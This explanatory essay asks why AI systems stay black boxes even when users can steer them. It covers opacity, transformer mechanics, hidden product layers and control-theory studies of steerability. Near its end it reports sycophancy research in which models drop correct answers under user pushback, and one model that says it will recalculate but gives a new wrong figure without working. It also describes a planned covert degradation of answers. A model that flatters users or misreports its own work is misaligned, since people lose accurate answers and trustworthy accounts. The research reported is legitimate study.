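# Why an AI system can be a black box even when a user can steer its outputs

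## What is a black box, and what does the user of an AI system control?

Researchers and journalists often describe AI systems such as chatbots and image generators as black boxes. Some people who work with these tools every day disagree, because they can get the result they want by adjusting their prompts. A prompt is the text or image that a user gives to the system. The user looks at the result, revises the prompt and tries again until the result is good enough. This works, often very well, and it gives the user real control over the output. Whether that control shows that the system is not a black box depends on what "black box" means.

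In science and engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose internal process that person does not know. The definition does not involve control, so a system can respond closely to its user's wishes and still be a black box. The user can already observe the inputs and outputs, so the system stops being a black box to that user only if they also know something about the process between them.

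### Opaque to whom, and why

It makes sense to call a system a black box "to me". Philosophers call this opacity, and many of them start from a definition that is relative to a person. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity this way for scientific simulations, which run through more calculations than any scientist could check. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether and why the result holds. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them, given human limits. So a program can be less opaque to its programmers than to its users, and can become less opaque over time.

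Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, seems right to reject the view that none of the steps are relevant to a user who only wants a good result. Beisbart argues that if relevance depended on a person's interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

Beisbart's other criticism of Humphreys is harder to answer. Humphreys does not settle how finely to divide a process into steps, which is a problem for language models as well as simulations. If a language model counts as a single step from prompt to answer, then every user knows all the steps. Nobody could know them all if every multiplication counts as a step, but it is hard to believe that anybody needs to. Beisbart discusses a repair that Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018, which defines a process as opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, however one divides it. This definition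 is somewhat beside the point for a language model, since the arithmetic is rarely in doubt and checking it would not explain the answer. Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. This suits AI tools better because it allows for degrees of opacity and for a user who can reliably get a certain outcome without knowing why it arises.

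A system can be opaque to people for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. In the second case the user lacks the training to follow the process, and in the third even experts with full access cannot follow it. According to the essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Burrell never defines opacity, and the complexity on her list is a variant of what Humphreys described, so the two accounts are largely compatible.

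Either secrecy or complexity can make a system a black box without the other. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, note that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. A language model with published weights is a black box because it is too complex to understand, even though its weights are public. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Several companies put theirs online for anyone to download.

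Publishing a model ends the secrecy about the model itself, but it doesn't help a reader who lacks the technical training. Even an expert who runs the model on her own machine and prints every intermediate number may still be unable to explain why one word scored higher than another. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) contrasts this with older AI programs, in which programmers wrote the rules down and somebody with access and enough background could read them in the source code. Training a neural network produces no such list of rules. A single weight does not generally correspond to a rule, because what the network has learned is spread across many weights.

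OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had a rather comic demonstration of this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is its account of how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the people who built the model, so neither secrecy nor lack of expertise stood in the way. It still took several months to find the cause. (In fairness, the early numbers did not alarm anyone, so nobody was looking very hard at first.)

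OpenAI's investigators worked largely from the outside, and their account does not describe anyone finding the cause by reading the model's weights. They noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. Training uses a score, called a reward signal, to make some outputs more likely than others. The reward signal intended to encourage nerdiness gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had then spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting.

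### From a prompt to an output

The general steps between a prompt and its answer are known. Suppose a user types "Write a note to my landlord about the broken boiler."

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and does all its further processing by arithmetic. The temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

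The activations pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, these layers are grouped into blocks with two parts. The attention part combines the activations at one position in the text with those from earlier positions, so the activations at "boiler" can reflect the word "broken". The other part, a multilayer perceptron, transforms the activations at each position separately. The result goes into the next block. Budding uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in". To make "Paris" the most likely next word, the blocks have to combine the words of the phrase with whatever the weights have retained about the tower from training. Anyone with the weights can record all of these activations, but they have no labels for what they represent, though researchers have learned to interpret some of them.

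At the top of the stack, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, but suppose the note can begin only with "Dear", "Hi" or "To", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Dear" therefore gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%, "Hi" about 24% and "To" about 9%.

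The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, so more probable tokens are drawn more often. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the note is finished. This randomness is one reason the same prompt can produce a different note on a second try.

Now the user adds the instruction "Keep it friendly." The new tokens in the input change the activations. Suppose the final scores are now 1, 3 and 0.

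| First token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 2 | 67% | 1 | 11% |
| Hi | 1 | 24% | 3 | 84% |
| To | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

The user gets a note that begins with "Hi" and correctly concludes that the instruction worked, although "Hi" would have come up about one time in four without it. But the user cannot see what changed the scores. At least two different changes could lead to the same 84% probability of "Hi". The word "friendly" may have raised the score of "Hi" and done little else. Or the extra sentence may have moved the activations towards the pattern for casual text messages in general, in which case the note may also be shorter and lack a date and signature.

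Someone who knows every probability still cannot work out the scores from them. Scores of 11, 13 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 1, 3 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. Converting scores to probabilities is the last and simplest step, and the probabilities leave far more undetermined about the layers before it.

Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it in a series of small steps. Numbers computed from the prompt guide each step towards a picture that fits the prompt. As before, the user sees the prompt and the picture but not the steps between them.

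### What the product adds

In the boiler example the user's words were the entire input. In a commercial product they seldom are. The user controls the text and files that go in, perhaps a few settings, and the decision to keep the result or try again. Around this the company may put several things that the user does not see or sees only in part:

- A system prompt, which is text that the company places in the model's input alongside the user's. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who collects examples on his weblog, describes system prompts as the hidden prompts that applications use to specify how they should behave. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, one line begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the source of the goblins, so it suppressed them with an instruction. That text is public, because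 OpenAI posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports. Companies also use system prompts for graver matters. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found weaknesses in how two of its 2026 models responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of its chat product.
- Retrieved text, such as search results or passages from a company's files, which the software pastes into the input.
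- Memory, meaning notes from the user's earlier conversations.
- Rewritten or inserted prompts. Some image tools have a language model expand the user's request before the image model receives it. Codex has a feature for pursuing a goal over many steps, and Willison found that it appears to work mainly by injecting further prompts automatically at the end of a turn.
- A choice between models. In Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page, the company explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models either go to a less capable model or get no answer.
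- Filters. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, known as classifiers, that look for biology requests and harmful outputs in its Claude Fable 5 model. When one of them fires, the request goes to Opus 5.
- Reasoning that the product hides or summarises. Many models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer, and the user may get a summary of it or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, the automated checks on Fable 5 also block attempts to extract the model's "summarized thinking".

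Most of this is ordinary product design, and some of it is meant to help the user. But it means that when a user changes one sentence and sees a different answer, other parts of the input may have changed too.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an unusually well documented case. In one paragraph of a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards would deliberately make answers less useful when they detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. This would be "not visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts this with the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, where the user saw a notice and got a weaker model.

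According to the longer passage Willison quoted, Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answer by modifying the prompt, by fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights) or by steering vectors (sets of numbers added to the activations while the model runs). Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Researchers objected loudly within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day for having "made the wrong tradeoff", and Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, and that programmers who reach the model through its API, the interface for other software, would receive a reason.

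A user whose request set off the original safeguard might get a mediocre answer, rewrite the prompt, and get a slightly better one. She could believe she was learning how to work with the model, because she couldn't tell whether it was simply poor at the task or Anthropic had made it so. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so very few people can have been in her position, but skill with prompts did not protect them. This opacity came from secrecy, so the company could remove it by announcing the restriction, but an announcement could not remove the opacity caused by the complexity of the model's layers.

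### Three questions about one answer

"Is it a black box?" runs together several things that a person might want to know about an AI system. It helps to ask them separately:

1. What will the system do?
2. Which parts of the input made a difference?
3. By what mechanism did the system produce the answer?

The definition of a black box concerns the system's mechanism, so a user may predict a black box's outputs well without understanding how it produces them. An experienced user knows, for example, that "Keep it friendly" tends to produce "Hi", though prompts control some features of an output better than others. Somebody who says "this is not a black box to me" is usually thinking of what the system will do rather than how it works.

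A person can predict an AI system's outputs well while being wrong about which parts of the input matter. Budding retells a case that Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019, about an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of horses. The horse pictures in its training set all carried a watermark, and the classifier was responding to the watermark. The tests did not expose this because the test pictures came from the same source, and anyone who tried more pictures from that source would have found the classifier dependable. Their predictions could have failed on a picture of a horse without a watermark, and they would not have known why.

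Finding out which part of the input matters is progress, but it does not reveal the mechanism. Budding imagines a network that sorts cats from dogs. Its behaviour might fit a rule about ears (pointy means cat, floppy means dog) or a rule about pupils (slitted means cat, round means dog). Without looking inside the network, a user could test which rule fits by giving it a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils. The rule that fits would describe the network's behaviour, but it would not locate the structure inside the network that does the sorting or show anyone how to alter it. A second network could fit the same rule through a very different internal process.

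## Why can someone steer a system without knowing how it works?

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats, cruise control and autopilots, has separate tests for whether you can make a system do what you want and whether you can tell what is going on inside it. A system can pass one test and fail the other. Researchers have recently adapted the test for control to language models and image generators, and can now say fairly precisely how much control a prompt gives and what a person has to know to work that out.

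### Measuring control

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation with a model as a control process. The initial state is whatever text is already there when the user arrives. The user then adds an input, the model produces an output, and the exchange repeats. A scoring program turns each output into a number or category that the experimenter cares about, such as sentence length, formality, or the number of cars in a picture.

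The reachable set from a given start contains every score that some series of allowed inputs can produce after a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the scores that are reachable from every start, though in practice Cheng and colleagues require only 90% of starts. Their example has four starts (a blank, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and prompts that ask for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four starts, they make up the controllable set under a 75% standard, but none of them would count under a 100% standard.

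Nobody can try every prompt, so the experimenter draws prompts at random from a chosen range, runs them and records the scores. The number of runs she needs depends on three choices. She divides the possible scores into N bins. She ignores any bin that a random run would hit with a probability below p. And she accepts a probability δ of missing at least one of the bins that remain. The number of samples, m, then has to satisfy

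m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

One random run misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent runs all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term in the brackets. The first term is there because m runs cannot land in more than m bins.

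Suppose the score is formality on a scale from 0 to 1, divided into ten bins, and both p and δ are 0.05. Then δ/N is 0.005, and its natural logarithm is −5.298. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is −0.0513. Their ratio is 103.3, so the experimenter needs 104 samples. With a hundred bins, the experimenter would need only 149. Cheng and colleagues checked the figure of 104 by running the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough in that case.

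Estimating the controllable set takes more conversations, because the experimenter has to repeat the exercise from many starts and each repetition adds a chance of error. With the settings in the paper, one workable plan for 95% confidence overall is 64 starts with 198 conversations from each, or nearly 13,000 conversations in total.

The formula includes nothing about the model's weights or layers, and it assumes nothing about how the model turns a prompt into an answer. The same 104 samples would be enough for any system whose responses somebody could sort into ten bins. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, because they treat the models as black boxes, their framework cannot diagnose the internal causes when control fails. It cannot diagnose them when control succeeds either. A person could therefore have a statistical guarantee about what she can get a model to do without knowing how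 the model does it.

The guarantee applies only to the prompts, starts and scoring program that the experimenter chose. A score outside the estimated set might still be reachable with a cleverer prompt, or with an ordinary prompt one time in a thousand.

### How much control prompts give

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, to write a story at a stated level of formality. After each failed attempt, they told the model which level they had requested, which level it had produced and whether the story was too formal or too informal, which is better feedback than most users give. When the first prompt contained only the request, no model was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal language. When the first prompt also included five example texts at different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level by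 the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

Even with the examples, the models often overshot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31% formality, and its first attempt scored 99.72%. Told that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After further corrections, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and on the fifth attempt back to "at once". Other conversations went much better. In one, a model was asked for 25.65% and first wrote a text that scored 12.27%, but after one correction it reached 25.24%.

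A model that can produce every level of formality may still miss the one the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights). Larger models could reach more levels of formality. But without examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing a level at random would miss by 0.33, the average distance between two random points on that scale. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 with five examples in its prompt, so a good prompt seems to have helped more here than ten billion extra parameters.

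The results for images are similar. The researchers asked image generators for 0 to 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best generator, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Asking for more objects produced more, with a correlation above 0.9, so a user could steer the number up or down but could not rely on getting exactly twelve dogs. Two of the generators produced the full range of colour saturation levels, but the level requested had almost no effect on the level produced, with a correlation below 0.1.

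It is also hard to predict which requests will work. Gemma3-4B could reach every level of formality, which many people would find difficult to judge, but it was not fully controllable when asked to produce an odd or an even number.

These experiments used plain requests a person might type. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied control theory to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*, with a narrower target and a much more powerful search. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, chose a target token, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

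| Target token | How often the search found a prompt that worked |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

The true figures may be higher, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Some of the tokens a model had rated least likely of all became its top choice after four or fewer tokens were added. Among the targets the search reached in the last row, the unlikely ones did not seem to need longer prompts than the likely ones. The model's probabilities are therefore some guide to which tokens the search can reach, but it can reach some unlikely tokens too.

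A computer search found these prompts. For prompts of four tokens or more, it used gradients, which are calculated from the model's weights and show how a small change in the input would change the target's score. The researchers had complete access to the model's internals, which is unusual for people steering a model, but this did not give them an explanation. A gradient shows which way to push, much as the slope of the ground can guide a walker in fog to the bottom of a valley without a map. Bhargava and colleagues call the role of prompts in steering output probabilities poorly understood. They did prove, from the weights, a limit on what a prompt of a given length can do to the output of a single attention layer. That limit is a fact about the mechanism, but it rules out some outputs without explaining the ones that occur.

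An automated search can also find prompts that people do not. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to get an image generator to reproduce images it had already made, so every target was within its abilities. Raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) included two larger models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, in a test of how closely models follow requests to rewrite a text. It measured four qualities of a text (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), each scaled from 0 to 1, and defined the steering error as the straight-line distance between the requested and delivered levels. The median error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random.

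Much of the error came from side effects, meaning changes that nobody had requested. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. This is understandable, since difficult texts usually are more formal, but it is a problem for a user who wants an unusual combination, such as a difficult but informal text. The error was 0.404 when the request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. A user who only makes the common kind of request could easily conclude that she can control each quality separately.

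There is more encouraging evidence too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets that ranged from broad (show enthusiasm) to very specific (use the word "hooray"). With Gemma-2-9B, prompts scored about 3 out of 4 at every level of detail, against an average of 0.81 with no steering at all. Another language model did the scoring, and the score combined success on the target with fluency and with following the rest of the instructions. (Activation steering, which changes the model's internal numbers directly, did far worse than prompts on the most specific targets.)

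The results probably differ because the studies set different targets. Xu and colleagues checked how well an output showed a certain quality, while Cheng and colleagues checked whether it showed the right amount. Chang and colleagues also checked the amount, as well as whether the other qualities stayed the same. Prompts seem to be good at increasing or decreasing a quality and worse at producing a specific amount of it.

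Users therefore have partial control. All of these models are small or old by the standards of October 2026, and current ones may well be easier to steer, but steering them still would not require knowing how they work. If a future model delivered exactly 96.31% formality every time, a user could confirm this by measuring its outputs, without examining the inside of the model.

### Control without observation

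Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán defined two properties in control theory that distinguish steering a system from knowing its internal state. A system is controllable if inputs can drive its internal state to any chosen value. It is observable if a person can work out its internal state from its outputs, given the inputs. Kálmán's definition of control is more demanding than the one in *GenCtrl*, because it covers the whole internal state and not only a score for the output. Even with this much control, a person may be unable to work out the internal state, as can be shown with a very small system.

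Imagine a device with a keypad, a display and two registers, x1 and x2, which each hold one number. At each step t the user types a number u, and the device follows three rules:

- x1(t+1) = u(t)
- x2(t+1) = x1(t)
- y(t) = x1(t)

When the user types a number, the first register stores it, the second stores the number the first held just before, and the display, y, shows only the first. Suppose the second register starts at 500, and the user wants 7 in the first register and 3 in the second. The user types 3 and then 7.

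| Step | x1 | x2 | Display | User types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | |

The same method puts any pair of numbers into the registers in two steps, so the device is completely controllable. But it is not observable, because no display reading, however late, reveals the second register's starting value. The display always shows x1, which always comes from the keypad, so it would have shown the same 0, 3, 7 if the second register had started at −2 or at a million.

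An engineer who has the three rules can keep track of x2, because she knows that after the first step it holds whatever the display showed one step earlier. She could not have learned this from the display, because a device with only one register would produce exactly the same readings. A user who has only the keypad and the display therefore cannot tell that the second register exists, even though he has full control over it.

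The second register has no effect on the display, so a sceptic could fairly say that anyone may ignore it. This matters for AI systems because people who ask why a chatbot gave a certain answer want to know about the parts that produced it. The device shows that a person can control a system fully while part of its state stays hidden, but not that the cause of an output can be hidden from the person who controls that output.

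### Different causes, same outputs

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the output depends on the state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot open the machine. Moore proved that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

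If the longest run in an experiment on a machine had 1,000 inputs, a copy of the machine with an added counter could behave just like the original for 1,000 inputs and then give a different output on the next one. The results fit both machines equally well, so they don't show which one was tested. Restarting the machine and running more trials doesn't help, because the counter could be set to change the output only after more inputs than the longest trial had.

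Ordinary software can leave a tester in the same position as the machine with a counter does. Suppose a bank uses a program to screen loan applications. The program might approve everyone with an income of at least £30,000, or it might approve everyone whose postcode is on a list of prosperous districts. A tester tries 50 past applications, in which the people who earn at least £30,000 happen to be the same people who live in the listed districts, so both rules would produce the same decisions.

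| Applications | Income | Postcode on the list? | Income program | Postcode program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 50 tests | £30,000 or more | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| 20 of the 50 tests | Below £30,000 | No | Declines | Declines |
| The 51st | £45,000 | No | Approves | Declines |

The programs agree on all 50 tests, and the tester can steer whichever one she has. She submits an application like the first 30 to get an approval, or one like the other 20 to get a refusal. This works with both programs, so a test of control that uses applications like these can't distinguish them.

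This time the hidden part affects the decision. One program decides every case by income, and the other decides every case by postcode. The tester can fully control the decision and has predicted it correctly every time, but she still cannot say which of the two causes it. She could find out from the 51st application, the first from someone with a good salary and an unfashionable address.

Even then, she has ruled out only one alternative program. A third program might use income for small loans and postcode for loans above £200,000. If none of the 51 applications exceeded that amount, it would fit the evidence as well as the income program does. A language model's behaviour has far more possible explanations than that of a program that reads two boxes on a form. A user who finds that adding "be concise" reliably shortens the answers has tried it on a limited number of prompts, and many different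 internal processes would have given her the same results.

### When the size of the machine is known

Moore's rival machine needs extra states for its counter, so it has to be bigger than the original. Moore also showed that an experimenter who knows a limit on the machine's size can learn much more about it. If two machines have at most n states each and ever behave differently from their starting states, some run of at most 2n − 1 inputs will show the difference. For machines with ten states and two possible inputs, that means runs of 19 inputs, of which there are 2^19, or 524,288. An experimenter with a reset button could try them all and would then know how the machine responds to any sequence of inputs from its starting state.

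Knowing a limit on the rules a program might follow can help even more. Suppose the bank guarantees that its program looks at only one of the 20 boxes on the application. The tester takes one approved application and one declined application. She copies one entry at a time from the declined application into the same box on the approved one, restoring the original entry before she changes the next. The box that turns the approval into a refusal is the one the program uses. She needs at most 19 trials, because if none of the first 19 boxes changes the decision, the program must use the twentieth.

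Her trials settle the matter only because of the guarantee, and nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for a language model. A language model has a limited vocabulary and accepts a limited length of text, so in principle somebody could test every possible input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens. Trying a billion of them every second would take about 10^30 years, and people routinely give these models whole documents.

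Even someone who had the 10^30 years to spare, and so learned everything about the model's behaviour, might still not know how it works. For example, two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One adds them in turn, and the other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give 5,050 for n = 100, and they agree for every other n, so no list of inputs and answers, however long, could show which method a program uses.

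### Does a hidden difference matter?

If two programs always give the same answers, someone who only wants the totals can use either one without worrying about how it works. Most people who ask a chatbot to make a letter friendlier are in much the same position, and they don't need to understand attention layers first.

The objection holds only if the two methods agree on every possible input. A short piece of algebra proves this for the sums, but the tester of the loan programs had only seen them agree on 50 cases. Similarly, a user who has tried a lot of prompts knows only how the system handled those prompts. They may be the ones she cared about, but people don't choose all of their future inputs. In the loan example, if a new housing estate goes up outside the listed districts and well-paid people move in, the bank will start to turn them away.

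Even if two programs always gave the same answers, the difference between them could still matter, because people change programs as well as run them. If the bank wanted the sum of the numbers from 1 to n without the multiples of 7, a programmer could add one line to the program that counts, but the other program would need a new formula. AI companies also revise their models frequently, and two models that give the same answers today might give different ones after the same further training.

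It also depends on what counts as behaviour. The program that adds the numbers in turn takes much longer when n is a billion, so a user who timed the two programs could tell them apart. And a part of a machine that never affects the measured output can affect other things. Suppose the second register in the device with the keypad doubled its contents at every step and then added x1. If x1 stayed at 0 and the second register started at 1, it would hold more than a million after 20 steps. If that number were the temperature of a component, the component would melt while the display still showed 0. Control engineers use a separate term, "detectable", for systems whose hidden parts are guaranteed not to grow like this.

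## What does refining or varying a prompt reveal about the model?

Someone who has reworked a prompt for a letter ten times could compare the ten versions and their outputs to see which parts of the prompt matter. Often she doesn't learn this, because she was trying to get a good letter and paid little attention to what made it good. She can learn much more from a planned test with the same chatbot.

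### What happens in a refinement turn

Suppose the note about the boiler comes out too chatty, and the user types "More formal, please." It is natural to imagine the model going back over its draft, finding whatever made it chatty and putting that right. What happens is closer to starting again with more to read. The software joins the original request, the first draft and the new instruction into one long text, along with anything the product adds, and the model computes the next token from that text just as it did the first time. (Many services keep some activations from earlier turns to save time, but these are the same numbers that the model would get by processing the text again.)

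This input includes the first draft but not the scores that put "Hi" ahead of "Dear", so the model has no record of them to use or correct. The complaint doesn't change the weights, so "Hi" will be just as likely if the user repeats the original request in a new conversation and the product has no memory feature. The second draft may be much better, but it doesn't show how the model produced the first.

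Huang and Zhang (2026) relied on this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which studied what models do when a user pushes back on an answer. They sent each question, earlier answer and follow-up as a new request, so the transcript was the model's only link to the earlier answer, except that GPT-6 Astra also received an encrypted record of its earlier reasoning. They could also replace the earlier answer with text of their choosing. When they planted an argument for an answer that a model seldom gave, the model stuck to that answer about as firmly as when it was shown the text of an answer it had really given.

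### Success without any effect

Outputs also vary by chance, so a user can easily credit a new prompt for a lucky result. Suppose she asks an image generator for a logo and rewords her prompt after each failure, but every attempt has a 30% chance of being acceptable whatever she types. The chance that six attempts all fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so she has about an 88% chance of getting an acceptable logo within six attempts even though rewording has no effect.

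The user also stops at the first logo she likes, so the last prompt always seems to be the one that worked. She may save it as a template or recommend it to a colleague, even though it will work only 30% of the time.

Rewording a prompt often does help, but one failure followed by one success is weak evidence that it did. If the new wording makes no difference and the success rate stays at 30%, this sequence has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. If the new wording doubles the success rate to 60%, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The sequence is only twice as likely when the rewording works. A user who thought beforehand that these two possibilities were equally likely should now be two-thirds confident that the new wording helped, which is less confident than most people feel when a prompt finally works.

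### Changing several things at once

Users seldom change only one thing when they refine a prompt. A user might add "Make it formal, mention that the boiler broke on Monday, and don't sound angry" and get a better letter. The improvement could come from any of the three requests, the greater length of the prompt, or random variation between outputs. Users also have little reason to remove an instruction once the result is good, so a long prompt built up over months may contain many lines that nobody has tested.

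Refining a prompt within one conversation also adds every failed draft to the model's input. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect this can have, using 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems. In one, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers either gave the model the whole problem at once or split it into pieces. In the split version, the conversation opened with a question about how long Jay would take to be ready, and another language model, playing the user, supplied at most one further detail per turn.

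They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, performance was 39% lower when the details came one at a time. For two of the models, they also tried repeating the details:

| How the model received the details | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All at once, as a list of the split pieces | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
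| One per turn, with all earlier details repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One per turn, then all of them together at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The scores are out of 100, averaged over four tasks. The list of pieces did nearly as well as the original wording, so splitting the problem lost little information. In the last row, GPT-4o eventually received the same list in a single message, but it scored 14 points lower than when it received the list in a fresh conversation. It scored lower even though it had extra chances, because the simulation counted a success as soon as any attempt was correct. According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong drafts.

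The models' best results in the split conversations were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. So refining over several turns also makes the outcome depend more on luck, and that makes it harder to learn from. The study used simulated users and models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well hold up better, though the two models in the study that wrote out reasoning before answering did not hold up better than the others.

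In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people who generated 3D scenes from text, several participants found that small refinements had unpredictable effects. They began to rewrite their prompts entirely and treat each attempt as a fresh experiment. This removes the old drafts, but it also changes everything else at the same time.

### When the user objects

Users often refine a prompt by objecting to the model's answer. A user types "Are you sure?" or "I think that's wrong", and the model gives a different answer, often with an apology. It looks as though the model has checked its work and found a mistake.

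A model that changes its answer after a user objects is sometimes correcting a mistake. But language models also tend to agree with users whether or not the users are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model dropping a correct answer when the user has given no new information and a model correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. In both cases, the user sees the model change its answer after an objection.

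To separate the effect of a user's objection from the effect of asking again, Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with and without the objection, kept everything else identical, and compared how often the answer changed. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models, including some of the strongest of 2026.

On 240 short moral dilemmas, a fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion made GPT-5-mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than the control did. A mild challenge that stated no opinion added less than 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the other way round, moving 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the challenge. Across the models, sensitivity to opinions and sensitivity to challenges were almost unrelated, so a user who learns how one model takes criticism has learned little about the next. (Claude Opus 5 did not move.)

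The effects were largest on questions where a model's answers already varied between runs, but they also occurred where its answers had been consistent. In one dilemma, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 trial runs and again when asked to restate its verdict, but called it wrong after a user expressed the opposite opinion.

The researchers also used arithmetic questions, which have a right answer. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for four of the six polite kinds of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and under an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript, it had correctly worked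 through 54 rounds of a calculation. When the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong figure.

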